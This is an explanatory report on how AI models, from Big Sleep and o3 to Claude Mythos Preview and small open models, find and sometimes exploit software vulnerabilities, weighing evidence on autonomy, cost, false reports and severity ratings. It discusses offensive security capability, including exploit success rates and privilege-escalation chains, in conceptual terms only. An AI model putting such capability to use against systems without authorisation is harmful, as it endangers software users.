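# Wired's January 2026 report that AI models hunt software vulnerabilities on their own

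## What Wired reported and how software flaws are found

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could exploit, such as to read private data or take over the computer running it. For decades, people have looked for these flaws by reading code and by using tools that test programs automatically. More recently, they have also used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In January 2026, Wired reported that AI models had become autonomous vulnerability researchers, that they were efficient against hardened programs (software that people have reviewed, tested and repaired for security over many years), and that they were beginning to surpass people. This account is based on a short summary of the article, not its full text, so it may omit qualifications that Wired included.

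That is four claims, and each could be true without the others. The claim about autonomy is that a model can work through a program, find a flaw and show that it is real without a person steering. It is weaker if someone chose the file, supplied a hint or discarded the bad reports without saying so. The claim about efficiency concerns the money, time and false alarms involved in finding each real flaw. The claim about hardened programs requires results from software like the Linux kernel or OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web's secure traffic, because finding flaws in a small hobby project shows very little. The claim that models surpass people requires a comparison with experts who made a serious effort on the same code for a similar amount of time.

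### One flaw from discovery to repair

Suppose a small, free library for opening photographs contains a mistake. Each photo file includes the length of its caption, and the library copies that many characters into a fixed space in memory without checking that they fit. If a file gives a false length that is too large for the space, the library writes past the end, over whatever the program keeps next to it. Many other programs use the library, and its developers don't yet know about the flaw, which makes it a zero-day.

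Now a person or a model reads the code and flags the caption routine as a possible vulnerability. Until someone confirms it, this is only a finding. Many findings are wrong. For example, another part of the library might already reject long captions before the routine runs. People usually confirm a finding with a proof of concept, which is an input or short program that shows the vulnerability is real. Here it would be a photo file that makes the library crash. An exploit is a working attack that uses the vulnerability to gain something, and developing one can take much more work.

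The finder then writes privately to the maintainers, who run the project, review reports and approve repairs. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder publishes the flaw only after it is repaired or a deadline passes. Google Project Zero, a well-known team of flaw hunters, shows how it does this on its *Reporting Transparency* page. One entry lists, without technical details, a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline 90 days later, on 28 January 2027.

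Whoever receives a vulnerability report has to triage it, which means discarding spam and duplicates, running the proof of concept on the affected versions, working out when the flaw first appeared, rating its severity and passing it to whoever owns that part of the code. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), an account of how the Chrome browser's security team works, states that triage took from 5 to more than 30 minutes per report when people did most of it. At half an hour each, two hundred reports would take a volunteer more than two working weeks.

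A confirmed flaw usually gets a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of such flaws. The catalogue dates from 1999, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from NIST, the US standards agency. The MITRE corporation maintains it, and MITRE and a network of authorised organisations assign the CVE numbers. They can reserve a number before the details are final, reject an entry, or mark one as disputed when the vendor challenges it. A separate score from 0 to 10 measures severity. Under version 3 of the scoring system, NIST labels scores below 4 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or above as critical. A CVE is therefore decent evidence that a flaw exists, but a company's count of the CVEs its AI has found can mix critical flaws with trivial ones.

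The fix may be a single line that compares the caption's length with the space available. The maintainers test it and release a new version, but the flaw remains in every copy that nobody has updated. With open-source software, the fix can also reveal the flaw, since an attacker can read the change and work backwards to the problem. Security people call the time before users get the fix the patch gap. In Chrome, a change to the main code typically takes weeks to reach most users, so the team copies security fixes directly into the current release, depending on their severity. Triage, repair, testing and release then take a day or two, and Google regards the wait for the user to restart the browser as a significant part of the remaining risk. A fix to the photo library is harder to distribute, because every program that carries its own copy must release its own update.

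### What fuzzers and sanitizers catch, and what they miss

Long before language models, most automated searches for flaws of this kind relied on fuzzing, which means testing a program with huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. A typical modern fuzzer starts with a few sample files and alters them more or less at random. When an altered file makes the program run code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and alters it further. It may test hundreds or thousands of files a second. This would probably work well for the caption flaw, because the fuzzer would corrupt the length field sooner or later.

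But a program can write past the end of a space in memory and keep running. Testers therefore pair the fuzzer with a sanitizer, a tool that detects and reports memory misuse. One widely used sanitizer comes with the Clang compiler. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation says it detects errors including reads and writes outside the bounds of a block of memory, use of memory after the program has released it (a "use-after-free"), and releasing the same memory twice. The tool typically makes a program run at half speed and stops it at the first error. Its developers say it gives no false alarms, which makes it about the most impartial check the field has, and that matters once models start filing bug reports. It checks only code that actually runs, and it is meant for testing, not everyday use. It also can't detect flaws that don't involve memory misuse, such as a program showing one customer's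 photos to another.

Software can still have flaws after years of fuzzing, often for mundane reasons. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives several cases from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects. GStreamer, which handles media files on many Linux desktops, had been in the service for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. Its two active fuzzers reached about 19% of the code. By comparison, OpenSSL has 139 fuzzers. Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, had respectable coverage of around 60%, but the document viewer that relies on it also shipped with another library that contained a critical flaw and was not included in OSS-Fuzz.

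Better coverage would not have caught every flaw. Some flaws appear only when a number in the input has one exact value, and a fuzzer can run the faulty line many times without trying that value. In an example from GitHub, a function ran 1,910 times without revealing the flaw. Other flaws need very large inputs, such as one in the libxml2 library that needed more than two gigabytes, while a common fuzzer stops at about one megabyte. Others take a long time to trigger. Fuzzers usually allow a few milliseconds per input, and GitHub cites a proof of concept that took 12 hours.

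A person reading the code can see the magic number instead of having to stumble on it, and language models are attractive because they can read code too. An agent is an AI model that acts in steps, running tools and reading their results. It can open a source file, trace a value from one function to the next, guess which check is missing, write a test input, run it, read the error message and try again. The software around the model, which chooses targets, supplies tools and checks results, is called the harness or scaffold. A model can produce a fluent, well-organised report of a flaw that does not exist, a problem that fuzzing with a sanitizer mostly avoids because the fuzzer produces either a crash or nothing. The Chrome team now runs models across the browser's code but still finds fuzzing especially effective for flaws that arise when distant parts of the program interact.

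### The run-up to January 2026

Two early results involved SQLite, a small database engine built into many phones and browsers. In August 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the semifinal of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted artificial flaws in real open-source programs. DARPA (2024) reported that the competitors' systems found 22 of them, repaired 15, and also found one real bug in SQLite.

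That bug prompted a team at Google to try its own agent, Big Sleep, on SQLite. Big Sleep was a joint effort of Project Zero and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and Google Project Zero (2024) described the work in detail. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones, gave the agent a change with its description, and asked it to find related problems that the change might not have fixed. The team reasoned that there was probably another bug like the previous one nearby. In the successful run, the agent, which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, read the change and tried a test that failed because a component was missing. It then looked for a substitute and eventually crashed the program, in a slightly different way from the one it had set out to test. Its explanation of the cause, vague at first, became precise after the crash. One function had treated a special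 value, minus one, as an ordinary position in a list. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw had appeared in any official release.

Fuzzing had missed the flaw mostly because one standard set-up left out the relevant extension and another used an older version of the faulty function. The team then aimed a fuzzer at the right target for 150 CPU-hours and still found nothing. Even so, it called its results highly experimental and thought that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably do at least as well. The agent worked only partly on its own, since people had picked the program and the starting points, although nobody told it where the flaw was. In July 2025 Google Cloud credited Big Sleep, together with intelligence about attackers' plans, with finding another SQLite flaw that only attackers had known about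 and were about to use. By 2026 Google was running Big Sleep every day on new changes to Chrome.

Security researcher Sean Heelan used a much simpler method in May 2025. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes giving OpenAI's o3 model part of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and asking it to find use-after-free flaws without an agent or tools. The code belonged to a component that shares files over a network. Heelan had already found one flaw in it by hand and tested whether o3 could find the same one. Given about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and produced 28 false reports. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Given about 12,000 lines, o3 found it in 1 of 100 runs.

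However, another report from that larger test described a flaw that Heelan had not known about, in which one connection to the server could discard a user's record while another was still using it. When he read the report, Heelan also realised that the repair he had proposed for the earlier flaw was inadequate. In some of its reports, o3 had made the same mistake, and in others it had avoided it. Heelan estimated that roughly one report in 50 was true. He concluded that models could make expert researchers much more productive but were not about to replace them. The experiment is poor evidence of autonomy, because a person selected the code, named the type of flaw and read the reports. But it showed what a model without tools could do just by reading code, and was better evidence of that than anything public before it.

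The final of the DARPA contest, in August 2025, tested autonomy much more strictly. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the contest, report that the seven finalists' systems ran for around 143 hours without human intervention. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The results in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) were much better than those of the year before:

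| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first said the final had 70 planted flaws, which would have made the share found 77%, but later corrected that count. It reported an average cost of about $152 per competition task.

The jump from 37% to 86% overstates the progress somewhat. Zhang and colleagues note that the systems ran in a tightly restricted environment in the semifinal, while in the final each team ran its own system in the cloud. The organisers also supplied ready-made entry points for fuzzing, which real software rarely has, and a system scored for a discovery only if it produced an input that triggered the flaw through one of them. The contests tested whole systems rather than models alone. Five of the seven teams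 combined fuzzing with models that looked for flaws directly, and the other two left the search to fuzzers and gave the models supporting jobs, such as writing good starting inputs. The final therefore showed that a complete system could find and repair flaws unattended, but it is harder to tell how much the language model contributed.

On 3 October 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) that AI in security had reached "an inflection point". It based this claim partly on the DARPA final and other laboratories' discoveries, and partly on misuse of its own product. The company had caught a criminal using Claude to run a large data-extortion scheme that would once have needed a whole team. It also reported gains for its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tests such as CyberGym, a benchmark built from flaws in real open-source programs. Anthropic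 sells these models, so its claims call for some skepticism, but it also acknowledged in the post that many of Claude's abilities did not yet match those of security professionals.

About six months after Heelan's experiment, Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* counted 10 CVEs for OpenAI's agent Aardvark, 72 security fixes in six months from Google DeepMind's CodeMender, and more than 70 vulnerabilities on Big Sleep's public list. Irregular, which tests models for AI developers, had also found three zero-days by accident while building test environments. In mid-December, Axios's *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* still judged fully autonomous cyberattacks to be out of reach. That does not contradict Wired, since an attack involves much more than finding a flaw. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL issued a security release covering twelve zero-days.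 In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) relayed a statement by the security company AISLE that its AI system had discovered all twelve.

Few people now dispute that AI systems find real flaws in important software. People disagree about what makes this possible and what limits it. Some think a good enough model needs little besides the code and somewhere to run it. Heelan's experiment gave some support to this view, and later models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, have made the case much stronger. Others credit the system around the model, with its fuzzers, debuggers and filters. The DARPA finalists are an example. A third group thinks checking and repair are now harder than discovery, because someone still has to separate true reports from false ones and get fixes onto people's machines.

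## The case that models now find flaws on their own

The simplest explanation for the recent discoveries is that the models became good enough to find flaws on their own, and that everything around them only makes the work easier. Heelan's experiment only partly supported this, because o3 needed a lot of help and most of its reports were wrong. A much better model should need less help and make fewer mistakes.

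On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that seemed able to both find and exploit software flaws. The company says it did not explicitly train the model to do either, and attributes these abilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. At the launch, Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. At first it gave access to only about 50 companies and organisations.

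The company's researchers published most of the supporting evidence the same day. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they tested the model, what it cost and what it found. They had an obvious interest in impressive results, but gave enough detail about a few flaws for outsiders to check them.

### A one-paragraph request

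The researchers put a program and its source code in a container isolated from the internet and other systems. They started Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, and gave it a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability. The model then worked alone, testing its guesses on the running program and adding a debugger or extra logging as needed. At the end, it reported either that it had found nothing or a flaw with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it.

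They ran many copies of the model at once and asked each to concentrate on a different file, to avoid getting the same flaw hundreds of times. To decide where to start, they had Claude rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that reads data from the internet might get a 5. Another copy of Mythos Preview then judged whether each reported flaw was real and interesting, mainly to discard real flaws that would affect almost nobody.

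The model had less human help than Big Sleep had with SQLite or the finalists had in DARPA's contest. Anthropic's researchers chose the programs and wrote the first prompt, but the model decided which files to focus on and how to test its guesses. According to Carlini and colleagues, it found almost all the flaws without human intervention after that prompt. Outside contractors then checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

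A container, a debugger, a ranking of files and a second opinion are still a harness, though a simple one, and the researchers give no results without it. The evidence for crediting the model comes instead from comparisons with older models. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, the free fuzzing service, and grades the worst crash they can cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Each model ran once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases, level 2 about 100 times and level 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs. If the set-up was otherwise the same, as it seems to have been, it is hard to credit the difference to anything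 but the model.

In the comparison that attracted the most attention, researchers asked each model to write exploits for flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in another 29.

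The 181 counts successful attempts to exploit flaws, not separate flaws. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, traces the number to a chart in Anthropic's documentation for the model, where it is 72.4% of 250 attempts, five at each of 50 kinds of crash. The target was an imitation of one part of Firefox, without the sandbox that separates a web page from the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone could not have taken over an ordinary user's machine. Because the flaws were already known, the test measured how well a model exploits flaws and shows little about how well it finds them. The jump from two to 181 is still enormous, but the OSS-Fuzz test and the zero-days are better evidence of how well models find flaws.

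### The flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and other programs

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the networking code of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system that many firewalls and routers use. The flaw would let an attacker crash the machine remotely. The researchers ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total and got several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but as they point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the $20,000 is the fairer price. That figure presumably leaves out the wages of the people who set up the search and checked the results.

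FFmpeg, which decodes video for nearly every major service that handles it, had a 16-year-old flaw. A mismatch in how the software numbers the parts of a picture could make it write a few bytes outside its memory. The mistake dates from 2003, and a 2010 reorganisation of the code turned it into a vulnerability. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and also revealed other flaws, three of which the developers had fixed by the time of the report.

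These two flaws are impressive for more than their age, since some old code has simply had few readers. Researchers have written entire papers about how to fuzz media libraries like FFmpeg, yet all of that testing, plus every human review since 2010, missed the flaw. But Carlini and colleagues do not rate the FFmpeg flaw as critical and think it would be hard to exploit, so it shows how well the model can read code but is a poor example of danger.

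The model also found a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the network full control of the machine. It found many flaws in the Linux kernel, including some that an attacker could reach remotely, but after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of the remote ones because of the kernel's layers of defence. In nearly a dozen cases, though, it combined two to four Linux flaws to let someone with an ordinary user account take complete control of the machine. It also found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not write a working exploit for it.

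The researchers concentrated on memory errors partly because AddressSanitizer, the checking tool described earlier, can confirm them almost perfectly. They used Opus 4.6 on Firefox and reported 112 bugs, all of which proved real. The tool can't confirm logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. The April report lists complete login bypasses and weaknesses in popular encryption libraries, but developers had fixed almost none of these, so readers mostly had to take Anthropic's word for them.

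*Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) later gave more evidence about such flaws. In a search of 25 projects, Claude found protections that had silently stopped working, along with weaknesses that led to fixes in OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers. These findings may not have required Mythos Preview, since AISLE reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026).

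### Why Anthropic tested on zero-days

Mythos Preview had scored close to the maximum on many of the older tests, which ask a model to find or exploit known flaws. A worse problem with these tests is that the model may have read the answer. When the researchers asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux flaws, it referred to other people's published walkthroughs in a few cases. Testing with zero-days avoids this because nobody has written a description for the model to remember. The test is also useful to the developers.

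This argument seems right, but it does not exclude every kind of memory, because a new flaw can closely resemble an old one that the model has read about. Carlini and colleagues accept that the model mostly applied known techniques, and reply that most human experts do the same. Their reply is fair, since much of the job is recognising old mistakes in unfamiliar code. It can also be hard to establish that a flaw was unknown. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, counts 18 published findings that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. This does not suggest that the model had memorised them, since the developers may have found them after the model did, but it does mean that somebody else could find them too.

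The bigger drawback of zero-days is secrecy. In April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and describing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic therefore published hash commitments. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Even a slight change to the document changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the hash. If Anthropic publishes the document later, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published.

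A commitment proves that Anthropic had a particular file in April, but the researchers admit that it proves nothing about the contents of the file, which could even be empty. It becomes useful evidence only when the company opens it. The April report has 15 commitments, covering browser exploits, a bypass of a phone's lock screen, flaws in encryption libraries and more. Anthropic promised to open each one within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the developers. As of 17 July 2026, it had opened none of the 15 in the report itself. The deadline for flaws it had reported by launch day was 20 August, and it is unclear whether Anthropic met it.

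Some of the contents may have become public in another way. For example, AWS (2026) thanked Anthropic for reporting a flaw in Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor. Firecracker would fit the April report's description of an unnamed monitor, but the match is a guess.

Since May, Anthropic has also kept a separate, much larger ledger of commitments, and it has begun to open the entries, though slowly at first. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) noted in June that ten entries were still sealed past the 90-day limit, and that Anthropic's policy had so many exceptions that the real deadline was hard to work out. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, and its dashboard listed nearly a hundred public CVE records for programs including the Linux kernel, OpenSSL, FreeBSD and the PostgreSQL database (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone can download the details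 of an opened entry and check them against the hash, so the claim that Claude finds real flaws in important software no longer depends on the 15 sealed documents.

### From 198 reports to thousands of flaws

The number of serious flaws the model had found is harder to establish. By April, Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 vulnerability reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89% of the reports and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this agreement held for the remaining findings, the model would have found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

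The researchers do not say how they chose the 198 reports, and they probably did not draw them at random, since their stated practice was to send the most severe bugs to the human reviewers. Those may well be the reports that the model had explained best, or the ones for which "critical" or "high" was a safe answer. The sample was large enough, since the margin of error on 89% would be only about four percentage points either way if the reports had been drawn at random.

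Agreement about severity also does not show that a flaw is real. An expert who rates a flaw as high has presumably accepted that it exists. If Anthropic removed the reports that experts rejected before comparing the ratings, agreement could be 89% even if half of all the reports were false. The April report does not give a rate of false reports for this sample. For memory errors, the sanitizer largely makes up for the missing rate, but it does not confirm logic flaws or show whether a real error matters to anyone.

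Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, contains a much better test. By then Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 findings in open-source projects as high or critical severity. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of them. They judged that 90.6% were real, but this includes 28.2% that were less severe than the model had rated them, which leaves 62.4% that were confirmed as high or critical.

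The 89% exact agreement did not hold for these findings, where it cannot have been higher than 62%, or 69% if the false ones are left out. Even so, most of the conclusion survived. Applying the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings gives nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and the assessors had already confirmed 1,094. That is fewer than April's figures implied, but still a very large number for one model to find in a few months.

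The newer figures are similar to the old ones again. The dashboard for 2 November compares ratings for 1,868 findings and shows 88.0% exact agreement. This is probably a selection effect, because the comparison includes only findings on the ledger, which lists what Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and the company gives priority to serious flaws. By May the assessors had already moved nearly 500 real findings down from high or critical to medium or low, but the November comparison contains only 57 such cases. It therefore seems to leave out most of the disagreements.

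Agreement was also much worse at the top of the severity scale. Claude rated 302 of these findings as critical, and the firms agreed on 170 (56%). Including some that Claude had rated lower, the firms rated 189 findings as critical, far fewer than the thousand or more that Anthropic projected in April. Many candidates have not yet been reviewed, so the total of 189 may grow.

Maintainers have judged the findings more harshly than the firms have. Garrity calculated that, of the findings both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and has an interest in which ones people take seriously, but the ratings come from Anthropic's ledger. Maintainers know how people use their software, and a model reading the code may not, so it may overrate a real flaw that isn't very urgent,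 such as a crash in a feature that nobody switches on.

By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and confirmed 94.2% as real. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. The firms work for Anthropic, and the figure excludes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers' own fixes would be stronger evidence, but they had fixed only 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws by then. Even allowing generously for these limitations, the rate of true reports is far above Heelan's one in 50.

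### Support from outside Anthropic

Some organisations with early access have had similar results on their own software, although the figures come through Anthropic. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. This figure is especially persuasive because developers rarely fix code that has nothing wrong with it, but part of the increase could come from a longer or more thorough search. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team considered the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers.

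Alex Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook and Yahoo, made the boldest claim. "LLMs have now bypassed human capability for bug finding," Stamos said in Michigan Public's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026), an NPR story from the week of the Mythos announcement. Stamos dated the improvement to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November, so the claim did not depend on Mythos Preview and fits the timing of Wired's January article. But Stamos added that finding a bug is not the same as making it exploitable. The claim is also an expert's impression, not a measurement, and Stamos works for Corridor, a company that sells AI security software.

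The same story includes more quantitative evidence from Daniel Stenberg, who has no stake in the models and leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool built into cars, medical devices and much else. In 2025 his team received 185 security reports, many of them apparently written by AI, and fewer than 5% described real security problems. Early in 2026 the bad reports almost disappeared. About one in ten reports now described a vulnerability and most of the others described real bugs. Within three months the team had fixed more vulnerabilities than in either of the two previous years. Stenberg also ran an AI tool on curl, and it flagged more than 100 bugs in code that people and conventional tools had already reviewed. The outside reports improved in quality, but they are weaker evidence of autonomy because nobody knows how much work their senders did.

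The most informative outside account is *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, an October 2026 paper from Arizona State University by Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues. It describes using agents on the Linux kernel, Apple's kernel, Windows drivers, the built-in software of small devices, and web applications. The agents ran on generally available models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In Linux they found around 200 distinct crashes, and more than 20 of the bugs have received CVEs so far.

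One of the Linux flaws was a timing error in networking code that had gone unnoticed for over four years, although Google had been fuzzing the kernel continuously. An agent picked out groups of related functions and steered a fuzzer towards them until the kernel crashed. It then worked out the cause and wrote a proof of concept in several hours without manual effort. When the agent tried to exploit the flaw, it spent two days stuck on one of the kernel's defences, until a human expert found a way around it.

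The work on Apple's kernel has better examples of agents working independently. One flaw, in macOS since September 2023, was a reversed comparison just below a comment that described the correct behaviour. Another was more than ten years old, and to prove it, the agent had to write its own version of one side of a network protocol. The researchers once accidentally told an agent to use a decompiler that was not running. A decompiler turns a finished program back into something like source code. The agent switched to a more basic tool and still found flaws.

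But people still had to sort through the agents' findings. Most of the agents' suspicions about Windows drivers were wrong. In about 25 web applications, agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a proof of concept that they had run themselves. Agents then checked the reports again and cut the number by half, but the researchers still found many false ones among the rest. Some attacks worked only in the test environment. A proof of concept also doesn't establish whether the behavior it demonstrates is intended. In one case, an agent warned that one customer could read another's data, but the business meant both of them to see it.

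The agents also needed people to buy equipment. To check a suspected flaw in a Bluetooth device, one agent asked the researchers to buy a tool for recording the device's radio traffic, and suggested brands and models. In one such investigation, the recorded traffic showed that the device never used the suspicious code, and the agent withdrew its finding.

Bajaj and colleagues conclude that agents do best with a structured process of studying the target, narrowing the search, and forming and testing a theory. Simply asking an agent to point out flaws in a device's software worked much worse and mostly produced guesses that were hard to confirm. Anthropic had more success with a one-paragraph request, but under different conditions. Mythos Preview is a stronger model, and in Anthropic's main tests it had the source code, a program it could run, and usually a sanitizer to confirm its findings.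 The Arizona agents often had none of these when working on devices.

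## The case that the surrounding system does much of the work

Anthropic's set-up was simple, but it still ranked the files, ran many copies of the model at once and threw out weak reports. Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security company AISLE, thinks this kind of work matters at least as much as the model. Within two days of the Mythos announcement, he argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026) that the "moat" in AI security, the part a competitor can't easily copy, is the system and the expertise built into it.

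AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. BNN Bloomberg's *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* (2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, signed a letter of intent in October to buy AISLE, which would give Cohere the same interest. Anthropic sells models and has the opposite interest. Still, AISLE's system had been searching real software since mid-2025 and had found all twelve zero-days in OpenSSL's January release. Fort says it ran on models from several companies and got its best results with models that weren't Anthropic's.

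Fort divides the work into five jobs. The first is scanning a codebase, which may have hundreds of thousands of files, to decide which functions deserve a closer look. The second is detecting what is wrong once the right piece of code has been found. The third is checking the finding and judging how serious it is, and the fourth is writing a correct repair. The fifth, building an exploit, is optional, and defenders often skip it. Fort objects that the Mythos announcement presented all five as one ability, which made it seem that each needed the most powerful model available.

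If detection is cheap, a company could run a weak model over every file instead of paying for a strong one to look in the most promising places. Fort expects "a thousand adequate detectives" to find more bugs than a single brilliant detective who has to guess where to look.

### Eight models and two famous flaws

To test this, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant code to small or cheap models. The FreeBSD flaw is a missing length check, much like the caption flaw in the photo library. Eight models received the function containing it, along with a description of the function's role and the fact that the length came from the network. They had no tools and answered a single question. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text,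 often a word or part of one).

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. It depends on what happens when a counter passes its maximum and starts again. Fort gave an A-plus to GPT-OSS-120b, a larger relative of the first model, for explaining the whole flaw and proposing roughly the repair that OpenBSD had made. Kimi K2 got an A-minus for a partial explanation, and the other six ranged from B-plus down to F. The F went to Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly but described the OpenBSD code as "robust to such scenarios".

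A third test used a short Java program that appears to put a user's input into a database query but discards it first. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 noticed this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all three versions of GPT-4.1 did not, and neither did GPT-OSS-120b, which had done best on the OpenBSD test. Fort concludes that ability in security is "jagged", with no model best at everything. That is probably true, but the evidence is only three snippets, and each model had one attempt at the OpenBSD test, so some of the variation may be luck.

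Then Chase Brower, a reader, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a very fair test and ran both versions through the models three times each:

| Model | Found the flaw in the old code | Accepted the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
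| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run. The bottom three did exactly as well as a program that always printed "vulnerable" would have. Their success on the original code is therefore very weak evidence that they understood it, although some of them did correctly calculate how much space was left. In many of the false reports, the model assumed that the length could be negative, which is impossible in this code.

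Fort replied that these errors are why the system matters, since something has to catch them before they reach a maintainer. That's reasonable, but it narrows the original claim, because detection by a small model is cheap only if checking its findings is cheap too.

### Putting the search back

Critics, including commenters on the forum LessWrong, raised the more basic objection that Fort's models started with the faulty function, while Anthropic's model started with a whole program and had to find the function itself. Someone had already used Mythos Preview to find that function. For the OpenBSD flaw, Fort's models were also told to consider what happens when the counter wraps around. Fort acknowledged in the original post that his results were an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He added that a good harness narrows down the code in much the same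 way before prompting the model.

Fort tried to show this in his next post, *System Over Model* (2026), which introduced nano-analyzer, a deliberately crude scanner of about 1,700 lines. It goes through every file separately. A cheap model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it, then uses that briefing in a second request to look for flaws. Several rounds of sceptical review follow, in which the model can search the rest of the code for particular words. The scanner can't run the program or decide where to look next.

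Fort tried six models on the whole FreeBSD file, which is 1,653 lines long. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired code they correctly did not report it. For the three models also used in the earlier test, the scanner raised correct answers on repaired code from 5 of 9 to 8 of 9, but successful detections fell from 9 of 9 to 6 of 9. The longer file presumably explains part of that fall, and the sceptical review probably throws out some real flaws along with the false ones.

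The scanner then spent ten hours on the FreeBSD kernel, around 35,000 files, using OpenAI's tiny GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, but many were wrong. Fort's team took the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and examined them with the help of coding assistants. Some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug and prepared a fix. The team also privately reported a memory error that had been in the networking code for about 26 years, though its severity was still undecided when Fort wrote. The project's model use cost less than $100 in total, not counting people's time.

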